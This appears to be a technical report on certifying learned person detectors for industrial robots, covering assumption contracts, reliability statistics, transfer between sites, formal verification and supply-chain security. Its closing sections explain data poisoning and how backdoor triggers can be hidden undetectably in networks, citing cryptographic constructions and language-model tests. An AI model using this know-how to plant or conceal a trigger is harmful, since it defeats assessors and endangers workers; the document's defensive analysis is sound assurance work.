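Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, express the transfer of a guarantee to a real system as a formula:

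(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here m is the model engineers analysed, x is the data they used, w is the real system, e is its surroundings, and u is all four together. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". If the guarantee holds for the model and data, and the assumptions hold for all four together, the guarantee also holds for the real system. When a supplier sells an unchanged detector to another factory, m and x stay the same while w and e change. The integrator could therefore keep all the earlier evidence and check only the assumptions, A, provided A is complete.

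A contract can also make a component seem more reliable than it is. *ScenicProver* (2025), a tool for verifying systems with learned parts, calculates the probability that a run of the system satisfies A ⇒ G, which is true whenever A is false. Suppose 20% of entries happen in darkness, which A excludes, and the detector misses everyone in the dark. In the other 80%, it misses 1 person in 1,000. The contract then holds in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.999 = 99.92% of entries, although the detector sees the person in only 79.92%. A buyer should therefore ask how often A will be true at its own site.

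With a learned component, even the evidence for G is limited. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses "perception contracts", which assign a set of permitted outputs to each true state of the system. For a person 2 metres away, the set might contain every reported distance from 1.8 to 2.2 metres. Engineers can then try to prove that the machine stays safe for any output in the set. But they can only check empirically, by testing recorded inputs and outputs, whether the network's outputs stay within the set. *CUBICS* (2026) makes the guarantee depend on the situation, but leaves combining the contracts of several components to future work.

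### What the contract for a learned component needs

An ordinary safety manual covers influences such as temperature and vibration. The contract for a learned detector needs those too, along with:

- the ODD, including light, weather, background, clothing, posture and speed;
- the camera, lens, mounting height and angle, with a tolerance for each;
- the sites, seasons and people in the training and test data, and how the supplier checked the labels;
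- the miss rate under each important condition, with the number of trials;
- the known failure cases, including those the supplier has not been able to explain;
- the monitors the integrator must run, and how the machine must respond to their alarms.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, would add the exact meaning of the outputs, including their units, coordinates, period of validity, uncertainty, and how the component reports that it does not know. If a detector with a blinded camera reports no people, the robot's software will treat the zone as empty. They also stress that such a specification records what the component should do and under which conditions, but does not guarantee that it will do so.

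### Moving a detector to a loading bay

Suppose a supplier's person detector is certified for use with a fixed camera in an indoor hall. An integrator wants to use it in a loading bay, where a heavier robot arm unloads pallets from lorries. The figures below are illustrative. "Repeat" means the supplier's test method still works, but someone has to run it again under the new conditions. "Void" means the old result supports no claim about the new conditions, so the integrator needs new evidence.

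| Assumption in the contract | In the loading bay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Certified camera, lens and software version | Unchanged | Design records, code tests and data records survive |
| 0 to 40 °C | Down to −10 °C | Hardware failure rates void below 0 °C |
| Camera fixed 3.5 m above the floor | Fixed at 5 m, shakes when lorries dock | Repeat detection tests |
| 300 to 1,000 lux, no direct sun | Darkness, headlights, low sun | Miss rates void |
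| Dry, clear air | Rain and exhaust fumes | Miss rates void |
| Staff in known workwear | Visiting drivers in their own clothes | Miss rates void for drivers |
| People walk at up to 1.6 m/s | Some run at 2.5 m/s | Repeat detection tests |
| Arm stops within 0.3 s | Arm stops within 1 s | Repeat stopping tests, recalculate the zone |

Capturing four frames, processing them and stopping the heavier arm takes a total of 1.325 seconds. Someone running at 2.5 metres per second covers 2.5 × 1.325 ≈ 3.3 metres in that time, so a one-metre zone is much too small. The zone and the detection tests both have to cover the full 3.3 metres.

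The integrator can still use the records and code tests listed in the first row and avoids the cost of developing a detector. But the certified miss rate, the main reason for buying this detector, does not apply to the bay.

Changing the bay may be cheaper than testing the detector for it. The integrator could lower the camera to 3.5 metres, heat its housing, keep out sun and rain with a canopy and curtains, and install constant lighting. A fence could keep the drivers away from the arm. Most of the original assumptions would then hold again, and the integrator would mainly have to prove that they do. It would still have to repeat the stopping tests and any detection tests the larger zone requires.

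### Can anyone list every relevant assumption?

The table lists only the assumptions somebody thought of, but anything the camera sees might affect a neural network's output. Before Kidd and Spivey's night-time braking tests, for example, few suppliers would have thought to write "no reflective strips" into a manual. If the set of assumptions A is incomplete, an integrator can check every one listed and still have no valid guarantee.

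Li and colleagues found that researchers also leave such assumptions out. They examined 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 that offered guarantees about computer-controlled physical systems, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. The papers often described assumptions about sensing and perception too vaguely, and rarely stated assumptions about neural networks explicitly. A complete list may still be possible, since researchers may not have tried hard enough to write one. The survey also covers academic papers, not safety manuals.

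A supplier could avoid the problem by writing a single catch-all assumption that the images at the new site follow the same statistical distribution as the test images. Li and colleagues give this as an example of an assumption that tests can refute. But it would mainly protect the supplier. It is of little practical use to an integrator, because no two factories produce the same distribution, and the contract would not specify which differences matter.

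Engineers can instead monitor the component in operation. Zheng and colleagues recommend having a monitor supervise the learned part and hand over to a simpler, verified controller if something looks wrong. The robot arm's backup controller only has to stop the arm. A light meter or a check for blurred images can show whether a listed assumption still holds. For unlisted assumptions, the monitor has to detect that a scene is unfamiliar, which is difficult and usually requires another learned component.

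Suppose unlisted conditions affect 1% of entries, the detector misses half the people in those conditions, and the monitor recognises 90% of the conditions. If the monitor and detector fail independently, 5 in 10,000 entries still fail to trigger a stop (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1), five times the limit in the example contract. Assuming independence is optimistic if both use the same camera. A second sensor based on different physics, such as a laser scanner, would help more, but the network would then contribute less to safety.

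A narrow ODD reduces the number of things that can go wrong, but it also means fewer customers can use the component. In a factory, a restricted ODD could mean a closed cell with fixed lamps and standard workwear. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls certification for arbitrary problems a "Herculean task", so it starts from one use case and five explicit, restrictive assumptions. It says engineers should be able to partly relax most of them.

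Testing on site can reveal problems caused by conditions nobody wrote down, such as something about the bay's floor or its workers that confuses the detector. But a test in June does not include the low winter sun, and a short test will miss rare events.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, offer a way to combine tests at a new site with evidence from the original one. They use data from the original site to estimate a range for each perception error rate, and calculate the whole system's worst-case risk within those ranges. They then use data from the new site to calculate the probability that its error rates fall within the same ranges.

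For example, suppose the original range for missed frames was 1% to 3%. If the detector misses 20 of 1,000 independent frames in the loading bay, and all error rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the true rate is within the range is about 97%. If it misses 50, the probability is close to zero, so the old guarantee is no longer credible. Peper and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic navigation task and a simulated car climbing a hill, so it is unproven in factories. Its results also apply only to the conditions in the new data.

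Site testing is the best of these responses because it depends least on someone having thought of the right assumption. Monitors are still needed for conditions that appear later, and a narrow ODD makes both testing and monitoring more manageable. But every site test reduces the saving from reusing a component. A good contract can shorten site testing by showing what to test, but it cannot replace it.

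### A repository of certified modules

Enyedi (2026), in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, proposes to collect certified software modules in one place. The proposal responds to AI assistants that now assemble software from existing parts and may choose unsafe ones. In a certified repository, people and AI assistants could use only modules that had passed four stages:

1. Automated checks examine the module's origin, its dependencies and whether others can reproduce its build.
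2. Human auditors review its security.
3. Testers run it in an isolated environment, in representative configurations.
4. The repository assigns it an assurance level and publishes it.

Each module would come with a machine-readable record of its origin, dependencies, security properties and assurance level. The record would also include an interface contract that lists inputs, outputs, valid ranges and conditions that must always hold. An assembly tool could then block connections between modules whose contracts do not match.

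Enyedi acknowledges that human review is hard to scale to thousands of modules, and that researchers still have to develop contracts that people can read and machines can check. The repository would also need rules for settling disputes and withdrawing old modules, a way to detect maintainers who have turned malicious, and controls that make AI assistants follow the contracts. The paper presents a design and does not report a trial.

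The proposal concerns ordinary software, and a person detector would only partly fit it. The repository could record the exact version of the network, the origin of its data and the supplier's signature. But a contract that sets valid input ranges works less well for a camera image than for a temperature between 0 and 40 °C, because every pixel can be within its permitted range even when the image shows something absent from the network's training data, such as a driver in a rain jacket. Testing in an isolated environment would also require images from many real sites.

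A repository for learned components would be more useful if it also collected results from the sites where integrators install them. The buyer with the loading bay could look for a similar bay where someone had already tested the detector and see which conditions caused problems. Integrators would have to agree to publish their failures. The FAA's circular shows that an authority can at least expect them to share such reports with the developer.

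## Measuring reliability, and whether the figure transfers

An integrator who finds test results from a similar loading bay still has to work out how much they prove. Suppose the detector there recognised all 500 people who entered the zone during the test. Its true miss rate is almost certainly higher than the measured rate of zero.

### How many trials without a miss

Let p be the probability that the detector misses a person during one entry. If the entries are independent, the probability of n entries without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. A detector that misses 1 person in 1,000 gets through 500 entries without a miss about 61% of the time, so a clean run of 500 can't rule it out. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below a limit, the supplier needs a test that a detector exactly at the limit would pass at most 5% of the time:

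(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) uses the exact formula to plan tests of a car detector. A limit of 0.01 takes 299 independent trials without a failure, and a limit of 0.001 takes 2,995. The 500 clean entries in the loading bay only show that the detector misses fewer than about 6 people in 1,000.

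To support the earlier claim that the detector misses at most 1 person in 10,000, the supplier needs about 30,000 test entries with no misses, or about 47,000 with one. It also has to set the number of entries in advance. If it responds to a miss by extending the test until the figures look good, or by retraining the network and testing it on the same images again, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

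For functions in frequent use, IEC 61508 limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives the approximate limit for SIL 2 as one dangerous failure in a million hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT). This probability falls to 5% when T ≈ 3/λ, so showing with 95% confidence that a component meets the SIL 2 limit takes about 3 million hours, or 342 years, of operation without a dangerous failure.

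Three hundred cameras in 300 factories could collect those hours in about 14 months, but only if the factories are similar enough to count as one test and nobody changes the software. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the statistical method in IEC 61508 applies only to software that hasn't changed at all. A retrained network would have to start collecting hours again from zero. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* cites an even stricter scheme, which requires 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, and notes that so many hours are hard to accumulate in practice.

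Hours are also a poor unit for a person detector, because an hour in which nobody approaches the arm doesn't test the detector. If people enter the zone ten times an hour, one dangerous failure in a million hours means one miss in 10 million entries. A detector that just met the limit of 1 in 10,000 would miss somebody about every 1,000 hours, which is a thousand times too often for SIL 2. A fence or a second sensor would have to provide the remaining risk reduction.

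Safety functions that rarely have to act need much less testing, because IEC 61508 limits their failures per demand. SIL 2 requires a risk reduction of more than 100, so the function must fail in fewer than 1 in 100 demands. A run of 299 trials without a failure could show this. The robot arm's detector doesn't qualify for the per-demand limit, because people walk up to the arm all day.

### SIL limits and learned behaviour

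IEC 61508's limits on failures per hour were meant for random hardware failures. Whether a learned component's errors should count against those limits depends partly on whether the errors are random or systematic, which is disputed.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) proposes calculating the probability of a dangerous output from a learned component in the same way that IEC TS 62998-1 does for safety-related sensors. That specification uses the statistical distribution of a sensor's readings, and the paper extends the method to learned components because their outputs also vary with their surroundings. In its example for SIL 3, the output would have to be safe with a probability of at least 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take 120 million trials without an unsafe output.

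IEC 61508 does not recommend artificial intelligence from SIL 2 upwards. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, written at Siemens and TÜV Rheinland, argues that this entry concerns AI that corrects faults in a control system or reconfigures it, not AI that performs the control function itself. On this reading, the AI's behaviour only has to be statistically predictable. However, the AI can be given a share of the permitted failure rate only if the training data represent the later use and every copy of the system operates in a similar environment. A supplier with a few hundred different factories would struggle to guarantee this.

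Supporters also see an advantage over ordinary software, whose developers usually don't calculate a failure probability. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* suggests that learned classifiers could therefore have better safety cases, if researchers can derive reliable limits on the classifiers' errors.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* warns that focusing on component failures misses failures that emerge only in the system as a whole. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* counts biased datasets among systematic errors. More data with the same bias would make a reliability estimate more precise but not more accurate.

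The miss rate depends on the site as well as the network, so it can reasonably count against the SIL limit of a particular installation, but printing it on the component's data sheet as a fixed failure rate is misleading.

### Why one average misleads

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows how testers can correct for the mix of conditions, which made such a difference in the earlier reflective-vest example. Suppose a program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses mostly cats and reports an accuracy of 94%, while another uses mostly dogs and reports 86%. If either tester weights the two recognition rates by the actual numbers of cats and dogs in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%.

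Wiesbrock proposes listing everything that can occur in the ODD, assigning a probability to each combination and drawing test cases according to those probabilities. Engineers can also use such a model to reweight tests they have already run, as an integrator with a supplier's old results needs to do. The categories should be fine enough that the failure rate is about the same throughout each one. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically, but considers a rough model better than none.

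In August 2026, Herd, Kelly and Trapp published *CUBICS*, a method that divides the ODD into situations by features such as rain, wind and time of day. With two values each, these three features give eight situations. Each situation has its own contract, with estimates of how likely the situation is and how reliably the component works in it.

The reliability estimate comes from counting r successes and s failures:

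belief b = r / (r + s + W)

uncertainty u = W / (r + s + W)

expected reliability E = b + a × u

W determines how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty, and a is the reliability assumed before there is any evidence. Herd, Kelly and Trapp set W to 2 and a to 0.5, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true rates over 5,000 cycles but remained more uncertain for rare situations.

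They then applied the method to YOLOv12, an object detector, which they trained on 70,000 road images and tested on 10,000 others. Each person in a test image counted as one trial, so the expected reliability is the recall, the share of people the detector finds.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Uncertainty | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 0.653 |
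| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 0.650 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.0053 | 0.581 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.0833 | 0.250 |

In the last row, with 5 people found and 17 missed, b = 5/24 ≈ 0.208 and u = 2/24 ≈ 0.083, so E = 0.208 + 0.5 × 0.083 ≈ 0.25.

None of these figures would be good enough for a system that protects people from a robot arm. The overall figure of 0.653 looks very certain because it includes 24,650 people, but only 22 of them appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, so the poor result in those conditions barely affects the average.

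*CUBICS* treats the foggy result mainly as a lack of data, and suggests testing more in fog or not using the detector there. The counts already justify a stronger conclusion, because under the same assumptions the true recall in fog has a 95% probability of being between about 0.10 and 0.44, well below the 0.65 for clear days. The main reason for caution is that the 22 people might come from just a few images.

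The expected value also suggests higher reliability than the zero-failure test. After 2,995 trials without a miss, the formula gives an expected miss rate of 1 in 2,997, while the zero-failure test only supports a claim of less than 1 in 1,000. A safety claim needs the upper limit from the zero-failure test because the expected value is a best estimate.

With very little data, the result depends heavily on the starting assumption. The test images contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The formula gives an expected recall of 0.33, with an uncertainty of 0.67. That is more sensible than reporting 0%, but the 0.33 comes entirely from the starting assumption of 0.5.

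### The same detector at two sites

The following calculation is an illustration. It takes the three recall figures from the table and applies them to two invented sites.

| Situation | Recall | Share of people at site A | Share of people at site B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, daytime | 0.650 | 95% | 50% |
| Rainy, night | 0.581 | 4% | 30% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 0.25 | 1% | 20% |
| **Overall recall** | | **0.643** | **0.549** |

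For site A, the sum is 0.95 × 0.650 + 0.04 × 0.581 + 0.01 × 0.25 ≈ 0.643. For site B, it is 0.50 × 0.650 + 0.30 × 0.581 + 0.20 × 0.25 ≈ 0.549. The same component misses about a quarter more people at site B than at site A.

The overall figure is also less certain for site B. If recall in fog could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.44, the overall figure lies between 0.642 and 0.645 for site A, but between 0.52 and 0.59 for site B. The second buyer's decision may therefore depend on the 22 foggy cases, which were nearly irrelevant to the first buyer.

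If the supplier provides the counts for each situation, the integrator can do this calculation for its own site. It can often determine the shares without running the detector, by recording the light and weather and counting the people. But the calculation only works if recall within each situation is the same at the site as in the test. For example, fog at site B has to affect the camera in the same way as fog in the test images.

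### Testing whether a result carries over

Patel and Jung tested an assumption of this sort with a detector that finds cars in laser scans. The detector rates the uncertainty of each detection and discards any whose uncertainty exceeds a cut-off. Engineers choose the cut-off to keep the average share of wrong detections below a limit, such as 1%. Patel and Jung chose it in one condition and applied it unchanged in another. They switched between near and far objects, between clear weather and rain, and between public datasets, testing each change in both directions.

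Some cut-offs failed after the move. One that worked on the nuScenes dataset exceeded the 1% limit on the KITTI dataset in all five random divisions of the data. Each dataset had its own separately trained detector, so the result shows the risk of copying settings from one version of a network to another. In rain, cut-offs failed only for a looser limit of 10%. The average share of wrong detections rose from 9% to 17%, but a common quality score for the uncertainty ratings did not reveal the problem, rising slightly from 0.844 to 0.856.

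Each transferred cut-off that met the 1% limit discarded at least 71% of the correct detections. A person detector could likewise avoid nearly all false alarms by failing to detect most people. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target that limits missed objects.

These results treat every frame as an independent trial, but consecutive frames in nuScenes are not independent because they are half a second apart and show the same cars from almost the same position. Patel and Jung got a definite answer in 168 of 240 comparisons when they counted each frame as a trial, but in only 5 when they counted each continuous recording as one trial. For a limit of 1%, they would have needed 299 recordings to choose a cut-off and another 368 to test it, and the nuScenes validation set has 150.

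The same problem affects a factory test. Suppose 50 workers produce 30,000 entries, or 600 each, and the detector misses none of them. If it has trouble with a build or way of walking that none of the 50 have, more entries by the same people won't reveal it. A standard correction for clustered data divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of entries per worker and ρ measures how similar one worker's results are to each other. If ρ is 0.1, the 30,000 entries are worth about 490 independent ones. They support a claim of 1 miss in about 160, rather than the 1 in 10,000 that 30,000 independent entries would support. With no misses in the data, the supplier can't estimate ρ, so recruiting more people is better than recording the same ones for longer.

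### Wrong labels, missing conditions and combined components

An estimate for each situation also requires knowing which situation the component was in. When this is uncertain, *CUBICS* divides the evidence among the possible situations according to their probabilities. If the probability of rain is 80%, a miss adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

Wrong labels can badly distort a recall estimate. If 1% of the clear-daytime cases were mislabeled as foggy, they would add about 28 people found and 15 missed to the foggy group. The expected recall in fog would double from 0.25 to about 0.51. Herd, Kelly and Trapp saw a similar effect when they deliberately moved evidence between groups, but concluded that such errors mainly blur the differences between them and don't create false precision. In this example, however, the uncertainty also falls from 0.083 to 0.030,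 so the wrong figure looks better supported than the right one.

Conditions missing from the test are even harder to deal with. If 3,000 randomly chosen entries at one site include nobody in a wheelchair, wheelchair users probably make up less than 0.1% of entries there. Even if the detector missed all of them, the overall miss rate at that site would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points. But the same test would not show how reliable the detector is at a rehabilitation clinic, where wheelchair users are much more common. The National Academies point out that developers cannot check before deployment whether their examples of unfamiliar inputs represent the ones that will occur later.

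Describing situations with more features helps only up to a point, because ten features with two values each give 1,024 situations, many of which would have hardly any data. *CUBICS* also assumes a constant failure rate within each situation and gives old observations the same weight as new ones, which is a drawback once the data span years of service.

The method also has no tested way to combine several components, and multiplying their miss rates can greatly underestimate how often they all miss the same person. Suppose two detectors each miss everybody in fog and nobody otherwise, and 1% of entries happen in fog, so each has a miss rate of 1 in 100. If they failed independently, both would miss the same person in 1 of 10,000 entries, but because they both fail in fog, this happens in 1 of 100.

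### A two-stage statistical certificate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes turning statistics of this kind into a certification procedure. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of disturbances the system must withstand, ε. The developer then uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper limit on the failure probability. The system passes if this limit is no higher than δ.

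RoMA starts with one image that the network classifies correctly and creates many slightly altered versions of it. For each version, it records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer. If these values follow a normal distribution, possibly after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the distribution to calculate how often the network would misclassify such versions. gRoMA repeats this for a random selection of images from one category, such as "pedestrian", averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

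The best part of the proposal is that it separates deciding how many failures society should accept from testing the product. That decision is not a technical one, and Levy and Perl want it made publicly before anyone runs the tests. The tools don't need access to the network's weights, so a supplier could keep the weights secret. An assessor can also repeat the test after an update or with a new ε for another site.

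Their case study is an automatic emergency braking system. They take δ from aviation, at one failure in a billion operating hours, and divide it among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise according to how often each occurs:

Σ ωᵢ × P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ

Here ωᵢ is the frequency of disturbance i. The case study only describes the procedure. It contains no measured failure rate or number of images, and Levy and Perl call it a proof of concept that still needs validation on a real system.

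The target looks out of reach for this method. gRoMA calculates its margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires n = ln(1/α) / (2t²) images for a margin of t with error probability α. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. Testing that many images would take about 73,000 years at a million per second. The zero-failure test would need 4.6 billion trials, 500 million times fewer. The units also differ, because δ is a rate per hour while the tools calculate a probability per disturbed image, and the case study doesn't convert one into the other.

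The assumption of a normal distribution is another weak point. A probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the mean, and a sample of ordinary size has no data that far out to check the curve against. When RoMA was earlier compared with exact calculations for a small aircraft collision-avoidance network, its results were off by less than 1%. That is impressive for a rough estimate, but an error of one percentage point would be ten million times the one-in-a-billion limit. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the distribution isn't normal, and that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

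For a person detector, the choice of starting images may matter most. gRoMA uses only images that the network classifies correctly, so its result measures how stable the correct answers are. A detector that misses a third of all people could still score very well on the other two thirds. An assessor could use such a test alongside a measured miss rate, but not in place of one.

### What proofs and robustness tests can add

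Formal verification covers every input in a defined set, whereas testing covers only a sample. For example, engineers can try to prove that a network still detects the person in a particular photograph when each pixel's brightness changes by up to 1%, in any combination.

In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) applied formal verification to an airborne wildfire detector from the defence company Elbit Systems. The network is small, with 92,481 parameters, and compares two infrared images of 25 × 25 pixels. They first checked whether making a fire signal up to twice as strong could lower the network's confidence. They proved that it could not for 1,134 of 2,011 samples and found counterexamples for the other 877. A counterexample doesn't necessarily mean a missed fire, but no engineer would have specified a detector that becomes less confident when the fire signal gets stronger.

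The second, harder property required the detector to raise the alarm for every combination of blur, position and brightness within set ranges. Refaeli and colleagues proved this in 548 cases and found counterexamples in 212, while the remaining 1,251 reached the four-hour time limit. The description of the experiment gives 1,698 images, but the results add up to 2,011. Successful proofs took over two hours on average. The company uses counterexamples from this work to find the backgrounds that confuse the network and to retrain it.

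Unlike other evidence about a network, a mathematical proof remains valid in every factory. But each proof covers only small variations of one recorded image. A new site produces different images, so the supplier's proofs apply to almost none of the images the camera records there.

Scale is the other obstacle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 tools worked on 3,618 problems. The networks had up to 138 million parameters, but the organisers still describe neural network verification as an open problem. The competition's object detection task uses a simplified version of YOLO. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), its core network is much smaller than the original's and it takes images of 52 × 52 pixels. The detector in the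 road-image study used images of 1,024 × 1,024, with nearly 400 times as many pixels.

Assessors also have to trust the verification tool. The contest awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. A team at Stony Brook University used an AI coding assistant to build the second-placed tool in two months. Ladner and colleagues warn that tiny rounding differences between computers can change the result for inputs very close to a limit. A supplier should therefore leave some margin in its proofs if the camera's processor differs from the one used for verification.

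Proofs can reduce the amount of testing when they cover a large share of the inputs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates the reduction for a target of one failure in a billion runs. Testing alone would take about 3 billion runs without a failure. If a proof covers all but a fraction w of the runs, the tester only has to sample from that fraction, and the number falls to 3 billion × w. A proof covering 99% of runs would leave 30 million test runs. This could work for a network that processes a few measured quantities, such as speed and altitude, but it doesn't help much with a person detector, because there is no exact specification to prove it against.

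Robustness tests take fewer resources and work with networks of any size. Testers add fog, blur or noise to images and measure how much worse the detector performs. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) defines robustness as the difference between a detector's precision on clean images and on distorted ones, averaged over all distortions. Here too, the average can hide a serious weakness. If four distortions each lower precision by 1 percentage point and fog lowers it by 41, the average loss is 9 points. A detector that performs equally badly on clean and distorted images would appear perfectly robust. Buyers should ask for the result under each distortion, along with the precision on clean images.

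If a supplier has tested its detector with artificial fog of different densities, an integrator can measure the fog at its own site and judge whether the detector is likely to work there. The integrator should still check this with some real images from the site. Natural disturbances also aren't chosen to exploit a network's weaknesses, as an attacker's would be.

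## Assessing security and the supply chain

An integrator can estimate how often fog and glare occur, but an attacker can choose a condition in which the detector fails and create it deliberately. In the formula for the overall miss rate, that condition's share p(c) then rises from almost zero to 1, and the measured average is no longer a good estimate of the miss rate. A security assessor therefore has to test the component and also find out who could have tampered with it at any point from the first training image to the latest update.

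### From training data to the installed camera

Attackers can act long before there is a product. Suppliers often take training images from public collections or pay other companies to label them, and anyone with access to either can add false examples. This attack, called data poisoning, can make the detector less accurate overall or only on one kind of scene. Someone who only copies the data still learns what the customers' factories look like inside and which situations the supplier forgot to photograph.

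An assessor can check where the images came from, who could have changed them, and whether a random sample has correct labels. But a sample can easily miss a small number of poisoned images. If 50 of 100,000 images are poisoned and the assessor looks at 1,000, there is about a 60% chance that the sample contains none of the poisoned ones. Even if it does contain one, the assessor has to recognise it.

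Most suppliers start with a pretrained model, which someone else has trained on a large general dataset, and train it further on pictures of people in factories. Whoever made the pretrained model could have put a backdoor in it, so that the network works normally until an input contains a secret pattern, then gives the answer the attacker wants. The assessor can check who published the model and whether the supplier's copy matches the published one, and can test how the model behaves, but none of these checks rules out a backdoor.

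While the supplier trains the network, an employee or an intruder could alter the training program, its settings or the finished weights. To check for this, the assessor can review access logs and ask the supplier to train the network again and compare the results. But two training runs rarely give identical weights unless the supplier has fixed every source of randomness, so a difference doesn't prove tampering.

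The finished network is a file of numbers, and someone could replace it on its way to the factory or inside the camera. Comparing the installed file with the released one reveals a replacement, but it can't show that the released file was sound. Someone who steals a copy of the file can take their time searching for inputs the network gets wrong.

Once the camera is running, attackers can work without the file by changing what the camera sees or feeding false images into the connection between the camera and the processor. An outsider who can send many inputs and record the answers may also be able to build an approximate copy of the network. Assessors test for this by running known kinds of attack, and the result covers only those kinds, at the strengths they tried. KIOS, a research centre at the University of Cyprus, describes a 2024 report on such tests, TR 104 066, from the European standards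 organisation ETSI. The report covers how to generate test cases and how to decide whether a component has passed and when to stop testing. It does not cover testing the component together with the rest of the system.

Updates reintroduce all the earlier risks and add another, because whoever controls the supplier's update server can reach every factory at once. The assessor checks that the camera rejects update files that don't come from the supplier, blocks a return to old versions with known weaknesses, and can recover from a failed installation. But if an attacker has stolen the supplier's secret signing key, the camera will accept a malicious update as genuine.

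### Why passing tests cannot rule out a hidden trigger

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest supplier can hide a trigger that no feasible test will find. The proof relies on the same kind of assumption as encryption, that certain mathematical problems take impossibly long to solve.

One of their constructions works for any network and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the owner of a secret key can produce. The altered network checks each input for a valid signature hidden in tiny changes. If it finds one, it returns the answer the attacker chose, and otherwise it returns the same answer as the original network. An assessor who can only send images and read the answers will not find an image on which the two networks differ.

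More testing doesn't help to rule out a hidden trigger. Even if a trigger only had to match a secret 64-bit number, trying every possibility at a million a second would take about 585,000 years. A supplier's 30,000 test entries without a miss are good evidence of how the network handles people who walk past by chance, whether or not it has a trigger, but they are no evidence that it has none.

An assessor who can read the weights might notice the signature check. But for two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can hide the trigger even from someone who has the weights and all the training data. The attacker uses the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers at the start. The proof rules out a test that works for every network, but it doesn't show that a trigger in a camera network is always undetectable, because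 modern image detectors are much more complex than the two kinds it covers.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to a class of networks with many layers. The first layer compresses n input values into m using random numbers, and the attacker tampers with those numbers. This gives the attacker a secret pattern to add to any input, which changes the input a great deal but the output hardly at all. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

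distance between honest and tampered networks ≈ √(m/n)

attacker's advantage ≈ 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × β)

The attacker's advantage is how many times closer together the attacker can bring the outputs for two different inputs than anyone else can in a feasible time. If the first layer compresses 10,000 values into 100, the statistical distance between honest and tampered networks is about 0.1. An inspector with unlimited computing power, shown a network that is equally likely to be honest or tampered with, would guess right at most about 55% of the time. The attacker's advantage would be about 10²⁷/β, where β measures how much the later layers distort distances.

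The proof requires that the random first layer stay fixed during training and that the later layers roughly preserve distances. It doesn't cover ordinary image detectors, because their first layer is trained. Bogdanov and colleagues mention two other recent constructions that are closer to practice. One hides triggers in pretrained image classifiers, with a proof that holds against inspectors with limited computing power. The other targets modern classifiers and survived several defences in experiments. Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions: people without the secret key can manipulate the network more effectively than the attacker can with it.

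Defenders have a better chance if the attacker could only poison labels. Such a trigger works only if the training procedure can learn its secret rule from labelled examples. Kaneko (2026, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*) proves that a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can then learn the rule too. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule succeeded when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

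The proof applies to any type of network, but it is about reconstructing a trigger, and a defender also has to know that a trigger exists. An assessor normally has no examples of the trigger before an attack, but afterwards a supplier could collect suspicious images from its customers and work out what they have in common.

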